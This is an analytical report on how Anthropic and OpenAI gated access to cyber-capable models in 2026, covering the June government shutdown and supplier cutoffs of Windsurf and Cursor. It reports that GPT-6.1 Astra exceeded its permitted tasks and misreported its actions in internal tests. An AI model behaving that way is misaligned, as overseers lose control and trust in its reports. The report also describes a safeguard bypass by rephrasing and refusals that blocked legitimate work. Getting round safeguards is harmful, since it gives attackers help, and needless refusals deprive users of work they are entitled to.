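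Anthropic has kept this arrangement through two further versions, apart from an interruption in June, when a US government directive forced it to suspend both models. *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives test results for the November models. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable, the restricted version, scored 74.6% and Mythos, the unrestricted one, scored 75.3%, so the safeguards lowered the score very little. For the security tests, Anthropic gives only Mythos's scores, so a security company choosing between using Fable and applying for Mythos can't tell from them how much the safeguards would limit Fable.

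The price of Mythos has fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens, less than a third of what the first partners agreed to pay after their credits.

### From selected partners to applicants

Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 in August and set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On October 6 it opened its newer Mythos models to applicants through an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers.

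The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as responding to attacks and analysing malicious software. Individual applicants show a government photo ID and describe their work, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised simulated attacks. They must supply evidence such as a testing accreditation, staff certifications or published research. Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. The government helps to vet users of Anthropic's least restricted models, although its Department of War still treats Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

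Anthropic can check only some of the requirements of its *Cyber Verification Program*. Identity documents and public registries are easy to verify, and Anthropic's system keeps a customer's workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements. For background checks and company-controlled devices, Anthropic relies on the applicant's attestation. It is harder still to tell whether an approved team has permission to attack the system it is testing, which is partly why Anthropic requires data retention for customers in the programme unless they have an exemption.

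Specialized Access allows up to 25 users, and in Anthropic's developer console every administrator counts towards the limit. An organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Existing Glasswing partners move into this tier, so a partner that had given the model to more than 25 people would have to find another tier for the rest.

In April, about 50 organisations had access to a Mythos model. Six months later, a freelance researcher with a passport and a phone could apply for access to a newer one, though with safeguards set for defensive work.

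### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for models with dangerous capabilities. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, working on its own, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given a general goal. OpenAI based the judgement on automated tests and expert assessments.

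In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back a larger training run until August 28 while it tightened controls.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow within days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The company restricted the model's dangerous functions more than access to the model itself. The public version can review and repair code but refuses more advanced security tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused about nine requests in ten, compared with about six in ten for its predecessor, GPT-5.6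 Sol. OpenAI relied on classifiers and monitoring to catch what the model did not refuse.

OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user whose task pauses may be able to review it and continue, but a task run through the API stops. A company that sells an unattended overnight service built on Astra then has to detect the failure, restart the job and explain the delay to its customers.

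### Daybreak

OpenAI began verifying security professionals in February, when it launched a trusted-access programme with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as access to general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained for security research. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires legal attestations. From September 1, it also required individual users to have hardware security keys.

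OpenAI wrote in September that Astra's advanced functions would go first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. By the end of November it had carried out only part of that plan. According to OpenAI's Daybreak help page, Blue users have the standard safeguards on Astra unless their organisation also has Red approval, which individuals cannot apply for. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red as well. A freelance researcher who had joined Blue in August and waited for Astra would have met the same refusals as the public. Because OpenAI had given no date for its plan, the researcher would have had no promise to enforce.

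The table compares what the two developers offered around the end of November 2026.

| User | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5.2 | Astra with standard safeguards |
| Verified individual | Mythos 5.2 for defensive work | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on Astra |
| Organisation approved to simulate attacks | Mythos 5.2 with wider permissions, up to 75 users | Fewer refusals on Astra, and some specialised security models |
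| Organisation with the highest approval | Tests on critical systems, up to 25 users | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Company selling a security product | Separate approval for each product | Separate partner programme |

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model went beyond its permitted tasks and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

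Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The customers who most wanted the model were presumably those who needed that persistence for long, difficult tasks.

Stopping a model before release costs customers far less than withdrawing it afterwards. In the earlier example, a firm that had built only a prototype would lose $2 million, and one that had finished its integration would lose $6 million. Businesses already using GPT-6 Astra kept access to it when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision hurt businesses that had timed their own products for October, and OpenAI lost a launch around its developer conference. By the end of November, OpenAI's help page listed GPT-6.2 Astra but not GPT-6.1 Astra, so a firm that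 waited probably lost about two months.

OpenAI made this decision alone and published no minimum score for a model's honesty or for how well it stays within its permissions, so customers could not have predicted the decision and can't predict the next one.

### A retention rule that some customers could not accept

Unlike Anthropic's other safeguards, the 30-day retention rule it attached to Fable and Mythos in June conflicted with some customers' own obligations. Many customers with zero-retention agreements were in regulated industries, whose rules restrict who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or information that could move share prices. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also explains that a business must notify its own customers and update their contracts when it adds a supplier that holds sensitive data. The rule therefore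 required changes to contracts that Anthropic was not a party to.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models, and that financial, healthcare and legal firms were unable to adopt them. It cites GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as one reason. This probably overstates GDPR's role, since the law allows a supplier to store personal data under a suitable contract. Professional secrecy and existing promises to clients were likely harder obstacles. A bank that had built its systems around Claude could not move to the best version, while its less regulated competitors could.

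The rule hurt Anthropic too. In October the company filed a draft prospectus for a sale of shares, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that page 49 discusses Fable's data retention problem. He lists the problem among the reasons for a disappointing third quarter, in which revenue grew 45% to $16.8 billion. He also blames unpopular Claude models, the strength of Astra and possibly the season, so these figures don't show how much the rule cost Anthropic.

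On September 1, Anthropic announced its alternative, in which customers hold the data themselves. It had consulted a quarter of the hundred largest US companies and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Automated monitoring sends warnings to the customer, whose own staff review them. Anthropic does not charge for the service, but customers who store the data in their own cloud accounts pay for the storage.

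In late November Anthropic was still introducing the permanent system in phases, and in the meantime it let eligible customers use Fable with no retention for their internal applications. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this exemption is temporary and Anthropic "may modify or withdraw the arrangement". Customers can apply for the permanent system, but Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that applying does not guarantee access. A bank that builds on Fable under the exemption is therefore investing before the terms are settled. If Anthropic ended the exemption before the bank had access to the permanent system, the bank would have to stop using the model or break its own rules.

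OpenAI offered zero retention for Astra to eligible API customers at launch. But customers with zero retention must set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for monitoring safety while protecting privacy, before they can use GPT-6 Cyber, the company's most specialised security model. Both developers seem to have concluded that they can't safely offer their most dangerous capabilities without some way of seeing patterns across requests.

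### If-then commitments

The practice of tying safeguards to capabilities grew out of the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or development if those protections are not ready.

Karnofsky calls the capability a "tripwire". His main example is the ability to guide a malicious person through producing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model has this ability, the developer may release it only where determined users reliably fail to get that help, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do this should not release the model or even keep it.

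Such a promise is appealing because people who disagree about the danger can all accept it. Those who expect dangerous models soon get protections soon, and those who doubt such models will ever arrive expect it to require little more than testing. It also tells a company's security staff what they have to build and roughly by when. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary promises would serve as trials for enforceable government regulation. He acknowledged that the tests are imperfect, since a model may do better with different prompts or tools, and suggested setting the trigger early to leave a margin.

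When he wrote, OpenAI's framework allowed it to release only models it rated "medium" or below after applying safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI approved Astra on the grounds that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Astra might have passed the older test too, but OpenAI would have made the judgment itself under either test.

In its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause both release and development whenever its protections fell behind. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

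The case for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, leaving the world no safer. The pledge was also made before anyone knew what the safeguards would look like. But a pledge to pause is only needed when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and those reasons are strongest when competitors are close. With an exception for that situation, the policy probably requires only what Anthropic would do anyway. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic has told investors that it won't slow its development unless the whole industry does.

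Anthropic was still cautious in practice. Six weeks after the revision, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public although no pledge required it to, just as OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are good evidence of what the two companies wanted to do in 2026, but weaker evidence of what either would do if a safeguard were unfinished and a rival were about to launch.

### What a partner can rely on

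A published safety policy gives customers no rights, and the access programmes give them few. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A commercial agreement or purchase does not by itself guarantee access to Daybreak. Requirements can also tighten after approval. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic's Defense Access users need login methods that resist phishing and can no longer use long-lived access keys. OpenAI will remove the older GPT-5.5-Cyber model from its API in February 2027, and approval for Daybreak Red does not automatically include the newest replacement.

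How much a partner loses if Anthropic ends its access depends on how it uses that access. A company that uses Mythos to find flaws in its own software keeps the repairs it has made, so its investment is hardly relationship-specific. A security vendor that builds a product on Mythos loses much more, because the product stops working.

Anthropic approves each vendor's service or product separately and does not yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. OpenAI forbids customer-facing use under ordinary Daybreak approval and directs vendors to its partner programme. According to OpenAI, a vendor in that programme applies, discusses its plans, builds the product with help from OpenAI's engineers and then launches it. The vendor spends most of its money in the building stage, so it would be wise to get the conditions for launch, a notice period and an exit right in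 writing before building starts.

Pressure from large customers changed the terms more than any written commitment did. Anthropic revised its retention rule after banks and other big companies objected and OpenAI began offering an alternative. Smaller customers benefit from such changes but can't bring them about themselves.

### Learning against advantage

Staging produces useful information. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and Anthropic learned that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now took longer than finding them, so it began shifting its support towards that work. OpenAI used security researchers' complaints about unnecessary refusals when it trained its next security model. These accounts come from the developers, who have an interest in the programmes looking successful, but the flaws were in widely used software and the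 repairs protect people who never had access to the model.

The head start for defenders may be short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released Astra three months later. Anthropic was most worried about models without safeguards, and Astra had them, but its release showed that the gap between the leading developers was small.

The commercial advantage is harder to justify. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco compete with security companies that had to wait. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also hold stakes in Anthropic. None of this proves favouritism, since any sensible list of critical software companies would include most of these. But an excluded rival could not tell whether Anthropic had judged it less critical or had never considered it.

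Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be the best home for this work in the medium term. In early December it was still selecting users itself, with the US government involved at the highest tier. Security companies outside the programme received admission criteria and an opening date for applications in October, six months after their admitted competitors had begun. Anthropic could have reduced that advantage without exposing the model more widely by publishing both at the start.

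## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic set its own conditions for access to Fable and Mythos. On June 12, 2026, three days after it released the two models, the US Commerce Department ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either one without a licence. Anthropic could not meet this condition, so it switched off both models for every customer. The order lasted 18 days, and Fable returned the day after it ended.

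### From the launch to the order

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reports that subscribers to the main paid plans could use Fable at no extra cost until June 22 and would then have to buy usage credits. Some people upgraded their plans to try it during that period.

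Amazon's researchers tested Fable soon after its release. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that they got it to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question and took the finding to the White House. Amazon was an unlikely source for the complaint, since it had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, had committed up to $25 billion more and sold Claude through its own cloud. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter himself. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not confirm this at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call."

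An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) does not mention such a request. According to Anthropic, the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

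The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs an export licence where the general rules may not require one. The requirement also covered "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

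### Why Anthropic disabled the models for everyone

Americans could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

This is convincing for Fable. Anthropic described it as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a developer has little reason to ask users their citizenship. A billing address doesn't show citizenship, and a driving licence usually doesn't either. Business customers made the problem harder, because a request from a company's software doesn't identify the employee behind it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a company's internal tools or automated agents could pass a foreign employee's work to a controlled model without that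 person logging in.

The explanation is a little weaker for Mythos, which only a few vetted organisations had. Anthropic could have asked each of them to keep foreign staff away from it, but the organisations would have had to identify those employees on a Friday evening, and security companies employ many foreign engineers. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

### The 18 days

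On June 14, technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) counts more than 100 signatories, and Spencer Fane more than 80. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask, among other things, what criteria would end the restriction and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

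Customers had no good way to guess the answer. Anthropic treated the problem as a flaw in its safeguards that it could repair. But the official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security apparatus was hardened, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could not speed up that work.

On June 23 an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government. Three days later Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him as finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered the organisations listed in the letter's annex and their foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable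 remained unavailable. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, presumably because the government could list Mythos's users but not Fable's.

Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable came back on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. When a request is blocked, Fable's users are notified and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

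Anthropic's tests cast doubt on whether the original finding justified a recall. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic named could write the one piece of attack code in the report. Anthropic chose and ran these tests itself. The company also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler had cited the same centre when a member of Congress asked who had assessed the risk.

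### What customers lost and what they got back

Anthropic had almost no warning of the shutdown, and its customers had none. It posted a notice that evening, apologised and gave no return date. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown shortly after midnight. All of Anthropic's other models kept working, but the notice offered no help with moving work to another model, so businesses whose software called Fable by name had to redirect it themselves.

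Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the automation company Avantra, told ITPro that teams which had assumed any model could disappear overnight "barely noticed" the shutdown, while everyone else had to scramble (*What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, 2026). He gave no figures.

According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who upgraded between June 9 and June 14 if they cancelled by June 20. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese article based partly on Reddit posts, reports that some American users received nothing after cancelling. Customers in the European Union did better, because EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase. Neither of Anthropic's two public notices mentions refunds. People who subscribed in May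 apparently had no claim, since the plan still included Anthropic's other models.

After Fable returned, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it, at first until July 7. Android Authority reported an extension to July 12, and Anthropic later moved the date to July 19. The extensions gave many subscribers more time with Fable than the two weeks originally promised, although Anthropic did not present the extra time as compensation. Anthropic also gave some subscribers free credits in July, which its *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026) ties to the end of the offer, not to the shutdown.

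Cloud resellers waited longer for Fable to return. On June 30 Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms "as quickly as possible", but gave no date. The delay affected a large part of Anthropic's business, because nearly half of its sales go through Amazon and Google. There is no public evidence that Anthropic compensated the resellers, or that they compensated their own customers.

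The best-documented claim of harm comes from Legion, which makes tools for lawyers and has some Canadian developers working from Canada. Fable had been public for three days when it disappeared. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion's complaint as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Strong language was to be expected, because Legion was asking a court to lift the order, and a company that wants an urgent court order normally has to show irreparable harm. Legion gave no figure for its losses, and no other customer appears to have published one.

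Anthropic's own loss is also unknown. Citing the company's prospectus, ITPro reports that customers who pay by usage supplied 83% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Those customers paid nothing for Fable while it was off, but many probably used Opus 4.8 instead.

### Who bears the loss when neither side controls the condition

A customer cannot meet a licence requirement imposed on its supplier. Anthropic could apply for a licence or improve its safeguards, but Commerce decided whether either was enough. Because the requirement was outside the contract, the contract could only determine who paid for the resulting losses.

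Two kinds of clause usually excuse the supplier, so that it is not in breach and owes no damages. A compliance-with-law clause lets the supplier stop providing anything the law forbids. A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing, and some versions list government action among those events. Anthropic's standard terms require only that the company reasonably believe the law prohibits the service, which protects it even if a court later finds the order unlawful.

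This mattered because the order may have been unlawful. Mayer Brown explains that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that its export bureau had said in three advisory opinions that remote access to cloud software is not an export. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, to control access by every foreign person. Legion had asked a court to cancel the order, which would have restored its access, but it dropped the case once access returned, so no court decided the question.

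If the firm in the earlier example has finished its integration, and the product's $25 million value and the $8 million access fee are both spread evenly over a year, it loses about $1.23 million of value in 18 days without the model. If the developer doesn't charge for those days, the firm saves $0.39 million in fees, which is less than a third of the lost value, and is $0.84 million worse off. If an older model at the same price can do the work at 80% of the value, the loss is only about $0.25 million, so a working substitute is worth more to this firm than a refund clause. A firm with a take-or-pay contract would also need a clause that lowers its minimum, or it might pay for days on which it could not use the model.

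Customers could argue that the event was within Anthropic's control. By the official's account, Anthropic declined to pause the release, and it had said at launch that perfect resistance to such bypasses was probably impossible. But the June 2 executive order on AI, which set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government, expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Anthropic was therefore free to refuse the request, and it would be harsh to hold it responsible for doing so.

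The argument would be stronger in a second shutdown, which could result from Anthropic's own conduct. Spencer Fane reports that Lutnick's June 30 letter lists commitments by Anthropic to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep these commitments. Their detailed terms are secret, so customers might not see a second shutdown coming. Spencer Fane recommends that customers ask for compensation if Anthropic's conduct causes a shutdown, and for prompt notice of any threatened order. The firm represented Legion, so it is not neutral, but the June letter gives customers neither protection.

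### *Deployment Corrections* and the cost of withdrawal

Three years before the shutdown, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) considered in *Deployment Corrections* what a developer should do if it discovers after release that a model is dangerous. They noted that a model becomes harder to withdraw once other businesses rely on it, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate. Adapting the way security teams respond to computer breaches, they proposed that developers prepare for withdrawal in advance. The paper covers only models that the developer hosts, since nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

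They describe several corrections short of a full shutdown: blocking certain users, limiting how often people call the model, restricting some of its capabilities and forbidding some uses. In June the government demanded a restriction on users, and Anthropic shut the models down completely because it had no tool for sorting users by nationality. Limits on frequency or use would not have satisfied an order about who had access. The correction eventually applied to Fable was a restriction on capabilities, which took over two weeks to build and negotiate. Having several possible corrections helps only if the developer has built the relevant one in advance, and checking the citizenship of every user of a public product would be a heavy burden to take on in preparation for one unusual order.

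The recommendation that developers keep control over access worked as intended. Anthropic turned off two models worldwide in one evening, including on other companies' clouds. The same control made the government's order effective. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can't lose it this way, but gives up the newest hosted models.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams also want dedicated teams with response plans. Anthropic had doubled its staff working on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, but it announced a team to watch for reported bypasses around the clock only afterwards. An established channel might have brought Amazon's report to Anthropic before it reached the White House. Anthropic seems to have lacked a plan for customers, with a tested substitute and a standard refund.

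Another proposal is for developers to get downstream users' agreement in advance to make such corrections. Anthropic's contract already allowed it to stop service, and Legion sued the government instead of Anthropic, which suggests that the clause worked. Agreement in advance makes a developer more willing to act by leaving most of the loss with the customer.

Finally, they call for an industry-wide standard for corrections, which did not exist in June. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, if rephrasing a question really was enough.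 The June proposal has no method for combining the scores, and Commerce would not have to follow them.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams worried mainly that a developer would wait too long to withdraw a model because withdrawal is expensive. In June, the decision was made by officials who bore none of the customers' losses and were affected by them only through a lawsuit, an open letter and questions from Congress. The shutdown was also a mild test, since customers had had three days to become dependent on Fable and Anthropic's older models stayed available. According to a Zapier survey of 500 US executives cited by ITPro, 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service the next day. The figure rests on the executives' estimates, and Zapier sells software that connects many vendors' products, but the survey concerned the loss of an entire supplier.

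## Windsurf and Cursor: access cut over a rival's purchase

A government order caused the June 2026 shutdown, which affected every Fable customer at once. AI developers have also chosen to cut off individual customers. Anthropic cut off Windsurf in June 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would cut off Cursor. Windsurf and Cursor make coding tools that let programmers pick an AI model from a menu to write or change code. In each case, a competitor of the AI developer was buying the customer or was reported to be.

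### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf described the cut in *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now published by its later owner, Cognition. With less than a week's notice, Anthropic ended nearly all the capacity it supplied directly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the "Thinking" version of 3.7. Windsurf could still buy some access from other companies that host Claude, but it couldn't arrange enough in a few days to meet demand.

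Windsurf kept the three models available to paying users but warned them of possible shortages. Free and trial users lost access unless they used "bring your own key", which means opening an account with Anthropic, entering the account's access key in Windsurf and paying Anthropic directly. Windsurf also cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to steer people towards it. The American Bazaar (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4, then Anthropic's newest model in the tool, was available only with a user's own key because Anthropic had not given Windsurf direct access to it.

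Anthropic's explanation changed within two days. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced the cut on June 3 and said he had wanted to pay for the full capacity. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was giving priority to sustainable partnerships, according to TechCrunch's *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models*. On June 5 Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the main reason was the reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as calling it "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan gave limited computing power as a further reason.

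Van Klinken (2025) pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* that nobody had confirmed the purchase, so Anthropic had acted against a company that was still independent as far as the public knew. OpenAI never bought Windsurf, but the expected sale left Windsurf without normal access for about six weeks. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, took Windsurf over in July, and by July 16 all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing supports Kaplan's main explanation, though Anthropic was also adding capacity through Amazon.

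### Cursor, August to December 2026

Kaplan had wanted to save Anthropic's capacity for lasting customers and gave Cursor as an example, according to AllMind's *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf*. Fourteen months later, Cursor also belonged to a competitor. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI and its Grok models, obtained an option in April 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. It exercised the option in June, and the purchase closed on August 14. According to Fortune (2026), the aim was to create a coding agent to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, among others.

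On August 28 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract under which Cursor offered OpenAI's models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It cites two other Musk companies that are now part of SpaceX. Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. His testimony concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI does not accuse Cursor of any breach. It also says that its upcoming model, Astra, gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used its technology.

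Cursor's custom contract let OpenAI cancel only during a limited period after a change in Cursor's ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. That was 76 days after the notice and 90 days after SpaceX completed the purchase, so the contract may have set a 90-day limit. Cursor could choose an earlier date, and until the shutoff it would keep the existing models but receive no new ones. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after giving notice.

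International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". He said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the companies were talking. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less".

The shutoff did not happen. On November 12 OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2 the companies announced a new agreement, days after SpaceX had renamed Cursor as Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said that technical work by both teams had made the agreement possible and that it strengthened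 the protections on OpenAI's models and their outputs, but did not describe those protections. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Standard.

The cancellation window may explain part of this sequence. If OpenAI had let it pass, it would have been tied to a new owner it distrusted, with less leverage to renegotiate. Giving notice first and bargaining afterwards made sense even if OpenAI hoped to stay. That tactic hurt customers. Cursor's users apparently waited about three months for Astra unless they had their own keys, and any business that switched tools in the autumn did so to avoid a shutoff that never happened.

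### How far several suppliers protect a business

Cursor offered models from several developers, which limited what OpenAI could take away. Suppose a coding tool earns $100 million a year, and users value the replacement for a lost model at 80% of the original. If the lost model handled 5% of the work, the tool loses about $1 million a year. If it handled 60%, the tool loses $12 million. Assuming the replacement costs the same, these losses are also the most the tool would pay in extra fees to keep the original model.

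Truell had an interest in making the loss sound small, and a share of traffic can understate it. A programmer who sends one request in twenty to an OpenAI model may still cancel if that model disappears, and a company that has approved only OpenAI's models would have to stop using Cursor. The 5% also covered only the models Cursor already had, and Astra, which it was about to miss, might have drawn more traffic.

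Windsurf also offered several developers' models, but it lost the ones its users most wanted for writing code. In its statement, Windsurf listed Claude among its recommended models, and it had to discount Gemini to make the switch attractive. Connecting a second developer's models is fairly easy, and Windsurf wrote that building a "model wrapper" is not hard. The protection this gives a business depends on whether its users will accept the second model at the normal price.

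Cursor's users could have kept using OpenAI's models with their own API keys, or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. But *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that some of Cursor's most convenient features need model access that runs through Cursor itself, so a personal key cannot replace them. Users would also have had to pay OpenAI's standard prices separately.

Spreading work across developers protects best against trouble with a single developer. SpaceX's purchase made Cursor a competitor of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and any of them could have decided it was odd to supply a competitor. Claude handled a large share of Cursor's usage, so if Anthropic had applied its 2025 reasoning to SpaceX, Cursor would have faced a much bigger loss than the one OpenAI threatened. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that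 Anthropic instead promised more capacity for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic had reasons to stay on good terms with both companies, since Cursor was a large customer and SpaceX reportedly sells Anthropic $1.25 billion of computing a month.

Models that Cursor or its owner controls are less exposed to a supplier cutting off access, but they carry other risks. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot can't withdraw a model that Cursor has already downloaded, but Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC report. Cursor is unlikely to lose access to Grok, because SpaceX owns Cursor. That access improved Cursor's position against OpenAI, although SpaceX's ownership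 had provoked the dispute.

Cursor's negotiated contract gave it 76 days' notice, in which it could bargain and its users could prepare, while Windsurf had less than a week. A company that expects to be sold can also ask its suppliers about their change-of-control rights before it signs, and the buyer can offer less to account for them. Windsurf had no chance to do this because Anthropic acted on reports of a sale.

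### Telling a safety reason from a competitive one

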